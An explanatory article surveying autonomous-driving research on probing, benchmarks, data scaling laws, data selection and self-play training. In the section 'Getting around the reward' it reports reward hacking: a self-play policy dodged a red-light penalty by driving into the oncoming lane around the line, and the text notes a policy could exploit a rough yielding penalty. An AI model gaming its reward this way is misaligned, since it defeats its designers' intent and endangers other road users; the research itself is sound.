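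Two details make the 11-point gain less certain. Zhong and colleagues replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one, but took the 55% from tests of the original. They found that the two versions performed about equally on standard routes, but the versions may not do so on the changed ones. With only 100 changed routes, the difference also has a standard error of up to seven points.

The policy's training falls between learning from data alone and reinforcement learning. The policy was pretrained on images and text and practised in simulation, but it learned from an expert's corrections rather than from a reward.

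### Wrong predictions inside the network

A crash in a test doesn't show whether the policy failed to predict where the other car was going or predicted it correctly and planned badly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these failures with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted which square of an 8 × 8 grid around the policy's car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. If a probe succeeds where the same classifier fails on the raw input, the network has computed something useful about the vehicle's future position.

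The researchers replayed real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a simulator. They studied a policy trained by imitation, one trained by reinforcement learning, and a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. Before the imitation policy collided, the probe's signal for the area close to the car rose clearly only in the last ten steps, or one second. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres in that time, about the distance it needs to stop when braking hard. The policy trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but it had far fewer collisions to analyse.

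Jeon and colleagues examined only episodes that ended in a collision, which excludes those in which a policy detected a dangerous car early enough to avoid it. Their findings therefore do not show that the policies usually detect danger late. A linear probe may also miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

Another test resembles the paired routes of Fail2Drive. The researchers deleted other vehicles from the scene at random, which should make driving easier. When all of them were deleted, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. They had apparently learned to use other cars as a cue for where to drive, perhaps because the recordings seldom show an empty road. The effect shrank with more training data but did not disappear.

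To see whether predictions influence plans, Jeon and colleagues changed the predictions directly. They replaced *g*, the network's internal description of another vehicle, with *g* + *αw*, where *w* is the direction that the probe associates with a certain future position and *α* sets the strength of the change. They then used a second probe to read the policy's own planned path at a later stage of the network. In some cases they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the policy's path to see whether the plan would avoid it, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction.

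The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning policy, and 40 of 64 for the prediction model. In some cases where a mistaken prediction was corrected, a plan that had curved off course became straight again. So predictions about other cars help determine the plan, and at least some bad plans follow from bad predictions. But the evidence that correcting a prediction repairs the plan is limited, since only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake. The experiment also measured only plans decoded from the network, and did not test how the policy drives with the corrected prediction.

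### Altered scenes on real road layouts

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, started from nuPlan, a simulator and dataset built on recorded traffic and real road layouts rather than invented towns like CARLA's. They first searched its standard test scenes for hard cases and found 51 in which the leading planner scored poorly. In 28 of these, the simulation was at fault, for example because it started the car too close to an obstacle. In another 13, the planner made only basic errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line. None required a lane change that depended on another driver's cooperation.

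The interPlan benchmark has 80 scenarios, made by adding crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalkers or new destinations to recorded scenes. All the planners tested received object positions instead of images, and the learned ones had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving. The five learned planners scored between 4 and 25 out of 100, and the three rule-based ones between 31 and 42. The best rule-based planner had scored 92 on common scenes. A hybrid, in which a language model chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carried it out, reached 53.

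Part of the rule-based planners' lead comes from the scoring. Two of the three cannot change lanes, so they never reached the required lane in the 30 lane-change scenarios, yet they scored about 60 there because they drove smoothly and hit nothing. The third can change lanes and reached the required one in 52% of cases, compared with 17% to 40% for the learned planners, so a smaller lead remains. At accident sites, all three rule-based planners scored zero because their rules did not cover the situation. Nobody had extended the rules for the test, so interPlan is a better guide than Fail2Drive to how written rules perform in unexpected situations.

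These scores are for planners from 2024. The benchmark is still in use, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) builds a new set of rare scenarios from it.

interPlan cannot test a zipper merge, however. Hallgarten and colleagues found that nuPlan's simulated drivers do not react to a car in the neighbouring lane, even where the two lanes are about to become one. They brake only once the car enters their own lane, and a more assertive version that the researchers added waits until it is completely in. In the narrowing roundabout, car B would therefore never make room for car A while the two were side by side. A proper test needs a simulated B that sometimes lets A in. Researchers could then apply the paired method by keeping both cars where they are and changing only which lane the last car came from. Under the German rule, that one change reverses who should go next.

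## Scaling studies: what more driving data buys

To find out whether more recordings would help, researchers train the same kind of network on larger and larger amounts of data and plot its error each time. If a simple formula fits the curve, they call it a scaling law. A common formula is

*L*(*D*) = *E* + *B*/*D*^β,

where *L* is the average error on recordings kept out of training, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E*, *B* and β are numbers chosen to fit the measurements. The second term shrinks as *D* grows. With β = 0.4, each doubling of the data removes about 24% of it. The first term, *E*, is the irreducible constant, the error that would remain even with unlimited data.

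Drivers act differently at the same merge, so even a perfect model would make some prediction errors. But the constant fitted in a scaling formula also includes any error caused by a network that is too small or by inputs that omit relevant information, and the formula gives no way to separate these causes.

### Waymo's 447,000 hours

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, or about 5.6 million miles. The researchers trained 84 networks with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters (adjustable weights). Each network received five seconds of history and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

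The networks took processed scene features as input rather than camera images, such as the position, size and speed of each road user, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The results therefore concern the benefit of more data when other software has already recognised the road users and traffic lights, and do not cover systems trained end to end from their sensors.

For each of seven computing budgets, the researchers looked for the best balance between network size and the number of training examples. The best number of parameters grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples as *C*^0.44, where *C* is the amount of computation, so with ten times the computation, the network should be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were some 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same budget. Baniodeh and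 colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is alike, so a network needs many examples to learn the less common behaviour.

The prediction error fell as computation grew, but it levelled off towards a minimum, and a formula with a constant fitted the curve much better than one without. The minimum may reflect real unpredictability in traffic, but Baniodeh and colleagues think limited data, overlapping training examples and coarse scene features are more likely causes.

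After brief extra training to follow a route, each network then drove 30-second scenes in a closed-loop simulation with other road users, some replayed from recordings and some controlled by learned models that could react. The number of failed scenes fell as a power law plus a constant.

A scene counted as failed if the policy caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. The curve therefore measures similarity to human drivers as well as safety. If the recorded driver at a narrowing roundabout squeezed in ahead of a car that should have gone first, a policy that does the same passes if nobody crashes, while one that waits its turn could fail for making too little progress. A second careful human would presumably fail some scenes too, which may account for part of the constant.

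A car also records the drivers around it, which matters for learning local customs. Baniodeh and colleagues tested how useful those recordings are by leaving Waymo's own car out of the training targets. Ten miles of observing other vehicles improved predictions of the car's own path about as much as two or three miles of the car's own driving. All the observed vehicles were near a Waymo car, so observations from elsewhere might be less useful. Even so, a single car waiting at a junction for an hour could collect hundreds of examples of who yields there.

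### The cost of further improvement

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small network to plan a car's path from camera images. They used between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and measured how far the network's planned position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver went. With 8,192 hours, the average distance was 0.91 m. They estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000.

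The formula behind these estimates explains why the cost rises so steeply. With the largest measured error set to 1, the fitted curve is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 · *h*^(−0.396),

where *h* is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours the second term has shrunk to 0.038 and the total is 0.581. Removing all of the second term would improve the total by only 6.6%, so according to this curve no amount of data would buy a 7% improvement.

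However, that limit comes largely from the network. When Naumann and colleagues replaced its image-processing part with one about twice as large, the new network matched the old one's best error after only about 3,000 hours of data. The 273,000 hours therefore apply only to improving the original small network, and the "irreducible" constant could be partly reduced by changing the network.

The curves also differed by manoeuvre. Each doubling of the data removed about 25% of the reducible error in lane keeping but 21% in lane changes, where the error floor was also higher relative to the starting error. The error in turns had to be fitted with a different formula and began to level off near the end of the data range. At 8,192 hours the average error was 0.88 m for lane keeping, 1.54 m for lane changes and 1.73 m for turns. The overall average of 0.91 m mostly reflects lane keeping, which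 was the easiest of the three and made up 91.8% of the data.

### A rare case inside an average

The same curve barely reflects errors in rare situations. Suppose a car reaches a narrowing roundabout side by side with another car once every 140 hours, and each encounter lasts five seconds. Such encounters then take up about one hundred-thousandth of driving time, and 8,192 hours contain about 59 of them. Even if the network's error there is ten times the average, they contribute only 10 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.01%, of the total error.

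According to the fitted curve, doubling the data to 16,384 hours lowers the average error by 1.6%. If the network handled every one of these encounters perfectly, the average would fall by only 0.01%. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the average error alone whether the network has learned to take turns, and the curve would fit about equally well either way.

Turns give an idea of how much data the roundabout encounter might need. They make up 5.2% of the recordings, or about 430 hours, and the network's error on them was still twice its error in lane keeping. Recording 430 hours of the encounter would take 43 million hours of driving, nearly a hundred times Waymo's dataset. A fleet of several hundred thousand customers' cars could collect that in a few months, unless drivers follow the custom at only one junction.

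Distance from the human's path is also a poor measure of yielding. If the human stopped at the line, a model that stops half a metre short of it has the same error as one that stops half a metre past it, although only the second may force a circulating car to brake.

### When better predictions stop improving the driving

Naumann and colleagues also tested their networks in a closed loop, on two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Altering the training images to try to compensate for the simulator's appearance did not remove the plateau, and neither did using a larger planning component.

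Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a similar split between open-loop and closed-loop results, using 4 million examples from some 30,000 hours of driving in various cities. Half of the team was affiliated with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The open-loop error followed a power law, falling as *D*^(−0.188), where *D* is the amount of data, so halving it took about 40 times as much data. Closed-loop tests on 100 reconstructed scenes showed no such law. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first and more slowly after 200,000 to 700,000 examples. The score for obeying traffic rules rose overall but sometimes fell as data was added. Zheng and colleagues attribute this fluctuation to training that rewards closeness to the human path and has no term for rules. The study supports a power law only in open-loop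 tests, although Waymo's researchers cite it as evidence of one in both kinds of test.

Waymo's closed-loop results may have kept improving because its networks had cleaner inputs and far more data than Naumann's and Zheng's. Waymo's networks also predicted many possible futures, from which the simulation software chose a plan close to the consensus, while Naumann's network always produced a single path. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that they changed only the scale of one simple design, whereas many earlier comparisons set different designs against each other. Keeping to one design cannot be the whole explanation, because Naumann and Zheng also did this while adding data.

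Some evidence suggests that this last difference matters. In the CARLA simulator, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compares planners that output one path with a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible paths. Improvement slowed after about 8,000 training scenes for the single-path planners but continued at the same rate for the diffusion planner, up to the largest training set. A likely reason is that a network trained to output one path tends to average the paths that drivers take. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it, and more recordings only make that average more precise.

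Plateaus can have causes other than single-path output. Jeon and colleagues found that their imitation policy's closed-loop results levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. More data helped the network disregard distant vehicles, but not reliably pick out the one it was about to hit. Its internal predictions also improved much more for vehicles going straight than for those turning.

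Driving models can do much worse when they have to drive than when they only make plans from recorded moments. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested published models on 269 turns in three simulators built from real recordings. On turns in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded moments, the plans of four models succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases. When the same models had to drive turns in the simulators, they passed only 9% to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%.

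Most often the car left the road or hit something beside it. Collisions with other vehicles accounted for only about a tenth of the failures. Recordings of people rarely show a car entering a junction at the wrong angle, and turning the car by 4° as it entered made a model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters of an open-source lane-keeping model. Further training on driving logs raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and DAgger-style corrections of its own driving raised it to 76%. In two other simulators, where the model had not practised, the complete procedure raised the rate from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Without the examples from the model's own driving, the rates were 9 to 15 percentage points lower. More recordings of human drivers helped, but on their own they left out some of the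 situations the model needed.

### Choosing the data

If most additional hours of driving resemble the ones a network already has, developers can need much less data if they select which hours to add. Zheng and colleagues held the training set at 2 million examples and changed only its composition. They raised the number of examples of joining a main road from a side road from 643 to 2,569, and the open-loop error in that situation fell by about a quarter. If the overall curve applied here, the same improvement would take about 4.5 times as much unselected data, or 7 million more examples instead of 1,900 selected ones. The experiment covered only two situations, both chosen because the network did badly in them.

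The same researchers also excluded two situations from training, steering round an obstacle on a motorway and waiting to turn. A network trained on 50,000 examples did noticeably worse in them than in similar situations it had seen, but with 2 million examples the difference nearly vanished. The network trained on more data had apparently combined fast driving with steering round obstacles at low speed. This counts against the premise, in Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument, that rare cases have nothing in common. The result is less encouraging for priority rules, because no combination of ordinary French roundabouts would teach a network that entering cars go first at the Étoile.

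Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, used scaling curves to choose training data. They divided about 31,500 ten-second clips by city and ran small trials to estimate the gain from adding each city's clips. They modelled the gain from *n* clips from one city as *a*(1 − e^(−*n*/τ)), where *a* is the most that city can contribute and τ determines how soon the gain levels off. Their program then repeatedly added a clip from the city with the largest predicted gain. It selected clips from Boston and Singapore first, then Pittsburgh, while Las Vegas added little.

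This method matched the NAVSIM score of random selection with about 80% fewer clips. Choosing the clips about which the network was least certain did worse than choosing at random, possibly because many of those clips show situations in which people act differently from one another. The method is less suited to rare cases because it selects clips for the largest gain in an average score, so it doesn't favor examples of situations that hardly affect the average. NAVSIM is also the benchmark on which models that fail real turns do well.

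*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a public Waymo dataset built by searching for rare situations in logs of millions of mostly uneventful miles. The dataset's makers searched using hand-written criteria and a language model that can interpret images, and sorted the results into categories such as construction, cut-ins and debris. Even if a policy trained on these clips learned only from recordings, a model pretrained on text would have helped select them.

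### Mobileye's Meteor

Meteor, the search tool that Mobileye described in May 2026, automates more of this work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua begin by replacing the usual training goal. Instead of minimizing the average error over all driving, they aim for

min_θ max_s E[ℓ(f_θ(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *G*(*s*).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *s* is a type of situation that a person could name, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, and *G*(*s*) supplies many variations of it. The inner average covers one type of situation at a time, and training works on the type with the highest average error, however rare it is on the road. Averaging within a type also keeps a single mislabelled clip from dominating training, a known problem with methods that concentrate on the worst individual examples.

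Meteor searches for such types in an archive of millions of hours. A vision-language model has described every clip in about 120 words and rated features such as visibility and rarity. When the driving software makes a mistake, Meteor proposes a cause in words. In one example, the software seemed to miss people whose legs or heads were hidden, so Meteor wrote search queries such as "feet hidden by car hood" and retrieved similar clips. If the software does significantly worse on these clips than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes them on for training. Otherwise it treats the mistake as a one-off.

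This is all Mobileye's own account, which includes no failure rates from before and after training. Most of its examples concern recognising objects, where the right answer is fairly easy to establish, but yielding would be harder. Meteor's index records whether a clip shows a roundabout, so Meteor could probably retrieve clips of narrowing roundabouts. Under the German zipper rule, however, the right action depends on which lane the last car came from. If the descriptions omit that detail, the mistakes will look random and Meteor may discard them as unrepeatable.

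### Generated recordings

When an archive holds too few examples, developers can generate more. Mobileye has a companion tool, Genario, that produces artificial video of a failure Meteor has identified. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), it varies the weather, light, road layout and position of obstacles. In *M4World* (2026), a video generator adapted to a few clips of a truck hauling trees produced extra training examples, and a detector trained on them found such trucks much more often. The experiment measured perception and did not test driving.

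*OpenLongTail*, whose closed-loop results came up earlier, uses real rare events instead of inventing them. It takes footage from a single front camera and generates the side and rear views that a multi-camera driving model needs for training. This could make ordinary dashcam footage usable. The table shows how the driving model Alpamayo R1 performed in simulated rare events after different kinds of additional training.

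| Additional training data | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and NVIDIA's rare clips, with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and NVIDIA's rare clips, with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare clips from NVIDIA and Waymo, with real side views | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| Random clips and rare clips from NVIDIA and Waymo, with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

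Generated views worked nearly as well as real ones. But most of the improvement came from 10,000 ordinary clips, perhaps because training on them adapted the model to the task and the camera set-up. The rare clips accounted for the drop from 11.1% to zero, which, judging from the percentages, was a difference of about two scenes.

Collisions at complex intersections returned after Waymo's rare clips were added. The difference may come from a single scene, so it is weak evidence that the clips did harm. NVIDIA's collection had 62 examples of a police officer or worker directing traffic, while Waymo's had none. Two collections of "rare intersections" can therefore contain quite different situations, and a developer has to check for the particular one that matters.

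### How far the curves can be extended

The measured exponents are higher, and so less discouraging, than the value below 0.1 that Mobileye assumes. Zheng measured 0.188, and Naumann measured 0.396 for the part of the error above the floor. Both exponents are for average distance from a human path, in networks of a particular design.

Such curves can predict well when extrapolated a short way. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted a law to more than 200 networks that generate driving video. The law predicted, to within 3.6%, the error of a network eight times larger than any of them. However, the data stayed the same, and the networks did not drive.

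Naumann and colleagues' formula was less accurate when extrapolated to more data. Based on results up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that reaching a certain error would take 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192, two doublings beyond 2,048. For turns, the harder manoeuvre, it predicted 2,789 hours, about a third of the true figure.

Musk's 10 billion miles are about 1,800 times the mileage in Waymo's study. If the exponent of 0.44 held at that scale, a network that made the best use of the data would need about 25 million times as much computation. The study varied computation by somewhat more than a hundredfold, which Baniodeh and colleagues say is too narrow a range to establish a power law for closed-loop driving. The study therefore can't be used to predict either a high or a low crash rate for a fleet trained on billions of miles.

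To find out whether more data will teach a car to merge in turn, a developer needs a separate scaling curve for that manoeuvre. Zheng's experiment with side roads shows on a small scale how to start, by adding examples of one situation and measuring the error in that situation alone. For merging, the developer would have to measure how often the car takes its turn correctly in a closed loop, with other drivers who respond.

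## Self-play experiments: learning to drive without human recordings

Self-play provides other drivers who respond to the car being trained, which replayed recordings cannot do. A simulator places many cars on a map and gives each a destination, and copies of one network drive them all. Each copy receives the scene from its own car's position and controls only that car.

At first the cars move almost at random and crash. After each batch of simulated driving, the training program compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted. Actions that did better than predicted become more likely, and those that did worse become less likely. The updated network then drives every car, so the traffic improves along with the network, and nobody has to design a series of harder training scenarios.

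The same method has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In those games one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player who becomes strong against itself is also strong against strangers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that driving is different, because drivers have their own destinations but also depend on shared conventions. A policy can become very good at avoiding copies of itself and still follow conventions that no human driver knows.

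### A yielding game with two stable outcomes

Suppose car A is on a main road and car B is on a side road, behind a yield sign. Each can go or wait, and they will collide if both go. A car gets 2 points for getting through first and 1 for getting through second, and each loses 10 points if they crash. If both wait, neither gets any points. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes | B waits |
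|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. "A goes first" is a Nash equilibrium because B would crash by going, and A would drop from 2 points to 0 by waiting. "B goes first" is also one, for the same reasons with A and B swapped. The law requires the first outcome, but the payoffs give no reason to choose it over the second because they don't include the yield sign. Both outcomes would remain equilibria even if the penalty for a crash were 1,000 points, since no crash occurs in either.

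In a third equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 2/13, so they crash in about 2% of encounters and both stop in 72%. This equilibrium is fragile, because if A goes slightly more often, B does better by always waiting, and A then does better by always going. Self-play therefore tends to settle on a fixed order, and chance events early in training can determine which one.

In practice, a network receives many facts about the two cars and can use any of them to decide which goes first. "The faster car goes first" and "the car on the left goes first" both prevent crashes as long as every car follows the same rule. Two policies trained separately could each have a crash-free record and still crash or stall when they met. Cornelisse and colleagues cite research on the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy and simplified traffic games in which conventions learned through self-play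 worked poorly with human partners.

A designer can add the yield rule to the game by penalizing B for going first. A 1-point penalty is too small, because B still gains a point by going whenever A waits. Once the penalty exceeds 2 points, B does better by waiting whatever A does, and "A goes first" is the only equilibrium left. But to apply the penalty, the simulator has to detect that B failed to yield, which requires thresholds that traffic law does not specify.

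### From one merge to 1.6 billion kilometres

In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2019), Yichuan Charlie Tang trained a policy at Apple on a simulated merge whose lanes followed a satellite image of a real road. Two streams of traffic ran side by side for a short distance, where many cars on the left had to move right while cars on the right had to move left. Tang called this a zipper merge, although the cars did not take turns entering a single lane. Schester (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considers it closer to a lane change that a driver must finish within a fixed distance.

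Tang first filled the road with cars that followed hand-written rules and changed lanes only when they found a sufficient gap. These cars collided in fewer than 1% of trials but reached their intended exit in only 63%. A policy trained among them reached its exit in 95% of trials and collided in 4%. When copies of the learned policy replaced half of the rule-based cars, its success rate fell to 77% and its collision rate rose to 12%. It had learned to deal with one kind of driver, and if the rule-based cars always yielded, for instance, a policy could learn to drive very aggressively.

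Two further rounds of training mixed in earlier versions of the policy, and the final version succeeded in 98% of trials. Tang presents this as an improvement from 63%, but the two figures come from different traffic. Among rule-based cars only, the rule-based drivers succeeded in 63% of trials and the final policy in 93%, which is still a large gain from the equivalent of 278 hours of driving.

Six years later, another Apple team used several hundred thousand times as much driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which the team's policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost under $8,000, at the team's figure of less than $5 per million kilometres.

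The cars drove on eight artificial maps with 136 km of lanes in total. The simulator stretched, skewed and mirrored these maps to make 128 versions. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so training covered both. One network controlled up to 150 road users at a time, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, but not their destinations.

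The reward had few terms, but they covered more than arriving without crashing. Drivers earned points for reaching waypoints, moving forward and staying centred in a lane. They lost points for crashing, leaving the road, reversing, driving against the lane direction, accelerating or steering harshly, taking too long, and crossing a stop line at a red light. The main text also lists a penalty for running stop signs, although the detailed formula includes only red lights. The designers therefore supplied the rule that drivers should obey traffic lights. None of the listed terms covers yielding or taking turns.

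GIGAFLOW gave each driver different weights for most of these terms. Some drivers received only small penalties for crashing or running red lights, and the others could not tell which. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked for no reason. The aim was a policy that would stay safe without relying on others to cooperate.

Most simulated driving soon became routine, so training discarded about 80% of the steps, where the result was close to what the network had predicted. This filter serves the same purpose as Liu and Feng's remedy for rare events, but it doesn't require an engineer to find those events. In a shorter comparison, a policy trained without the filter levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes.

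### Merging without a rule for merging

To see how merging developed, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated an obstruction that forced several motorway lanes into one. Early in training the cars left their lanes and crashed. Later they stopped crashing, but only those on the right got through. After about 3 million km, cars from the far left lane sometimes got in. After about 90 million km, every car got through in 100 runs without an incident. The team also observed zipper merges and saw cars manage congested roundabouts, although nobody had scripted either.

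The paper does not report how often cars from the two lanes alternated, or whether circulating cars went before entering ones. But zipper merging could arise without a rule about turns if both queues are dense and the car nearer the narrowing always goes first. Once a car from the left lane has gone, the next car in that lane is a full car length further back, so the front car in the right lane is now nearer and goes next.

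Self-play doesn't always produce alternating merges. If the right lane has a gap, two cars from the left may go in a row, even if the law requires alternation. Under the German rule, whose turn it is depends on which lane the last car came from. The network receives only the current state, so once a car has merged, the policy has no information about its original lane.

On three standard benchmarks, the policy beat the best earlier results, which came from systems that engineers had trained or tuned for each benchmark. It had not trained on any of the benchmarks' recordings.

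| Benchmark (higher is better) | Best earlier system | GIGAFLOW policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan, with traffic that reacts | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax, based on recorded Waymo scenes | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The Waymax score is the team's own combination of progress, collisions and leaving the road. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. After reviewing each one, the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The policy received object positions and maps instead of camera images, so these results test its decisions and not its perception. They also provide little evidence of whether it obeys traffic law, since the nuPlan score, for instance, ignores red-light violations.

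In a separate test in GIGAFLOW itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents. For this test, the team gave every driver cautious settings, removed the random disturbances, let the cars make decisions more often, and made each car treat itself as slightly larger than it was. This average is more than three times the distance that US drivers cover per police-reported crash, but the comparison favours the simulation because every other driver was a copy with the same conventions. In the yielding game, two drivers who share a convention avoid a crash equally well whether it is "A goes first" or "B goes first".

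### Who goes first in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to use a self-play policy on a real car in their own city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes policies they trained on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. The map marked the line at each yield or stop sign, and the network received these lines as input. The reward did not penalize crossing a line, because most of these signs are yield signs and the researchers did not want the car to stop at an empty junction.

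They then staged 63 conflicts at intersections and roundabouts. One car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. None of the conflicts ended in a collision, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of them and the car behind the stop line in only 41%. If a coin toss had settled each case, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so there is no clear preference for either road.

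Sisask and colleagues repeated all 63 conflicts with the stop lines hidden. The order in which the cars went changed in one case, where the car on the side road began to yield once its line was hidden. Something other than the lines, perhaps position or speed, settled the order, although "the car behind the line waits" would have been as stable a convention as any other. An observer who saw 63 conflicts without a collision might easily have concluded that the policy had learned to yield.

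The policy did less well among cars that drove differently. In the CARLA simulator, where the other cars are scripted, it sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both braked, and then neither moved, which is the "both wait" outcome in the payoff table. Two of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

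The researchers also watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, no other car was at the junction or the policy did not need to interact with one. In another 24%, the policy stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Only this last group involves a failure to yield, which a count of violations alone would not show.

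The results for pedestrians were similar. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove past behind the person in 71%, and cut across in front in 15%. The reward had no special term for pedestrians, and the policy had learned to steer around them as moving obstacles. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision but is a poor substitute for stopping.

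### Getting around the reward

At some red lights, the policy avoided the penalty without stopping. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points if it touched the line. The policy steered the car into the oncoming lane, around the end of the line and through the junction. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what it was meant to encourage.

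Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and classified 16% as reward hacking. In the other 84%, the light had changed after the car crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation and their own simulator did not. They suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red. Nobody has explained why GIGAFLOW's policy ran very few red lights in CARLA even though, as far as the Tartu team can tell, its reward treated red lights in much the same way.

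A penalty for failing to yield would be harder to write, because Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general algorithm for detecting such a failure at a stop line. A policy could exploit a rough version of the penalty. For example, if it applied only when the other car had to brake at more than 4 m/s², the policy could learn to force that car to brake at 3.9 m/s².

The Tartu policies were also small and had trained much less than GIGAFLOW's. Each had about 600,000 weights, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's six million, and the one used in the staged conflicts had trained for the equivalent of 57 years of driving. On CARLA's routes the two policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. Larger networks made little difference in early trials, but Sisask and colleagues still expect scale to help. It may well reduce crashes and wrong turns, but it is less likely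 to correct the order at stop lines, because going first from the side road would still carry no penalty.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues add the missing convention by mixing a little human driving into self-play, which they call "spicing". They keep the reward minimal, so a driver gets 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and receives nothing otherwise.

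Training has two stages. Behaviour cloning first produces an anchor policy, τ, from a small set of recordings. The anchor then stays fixed while a new policy, π, learns by self-play with a penalty for departing from it. Training minimizes

*L*(θ) = *L*_RL(θ) + λ · E[ D_KL( τ(·|*o*) ‖ π(·|*o*) ) ],

where θ stands for the weights of π, *L*_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, *o* is what a car observes, and λ = 0.075 sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

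D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(*a*|*o*) · ln[ τ(*a*|*o*) / π(*a*|*o*) ],

summed over all actions *a*. Suppose the anchor waits at a junction with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. If π does the same, the divergence is 0. If π waits half the time, it is 0.37, and if π waits only 10% of the time, it is 1.76. The average covers situations that π itself reaches, so the anchor also influences it in places where no human driver in the recordings went.

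The yielding game suggests why a weak penalty might be enough. Crashing lowers the reward sharply, but the two orders earn almost the same reward, so even a slight preference for the human order can decide between them. Where the anchor drives badly, the reward can outweigh the penalty. The anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving was a poor driver, reaching its goal without an incident in only 37% of scenes with replayed traffic.

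The main test used 10,000 recorded Waymo scenes that the policies had not trained on. In each scene, one policy drove one car, and all the others followed their recorded paths.

| Method | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
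| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

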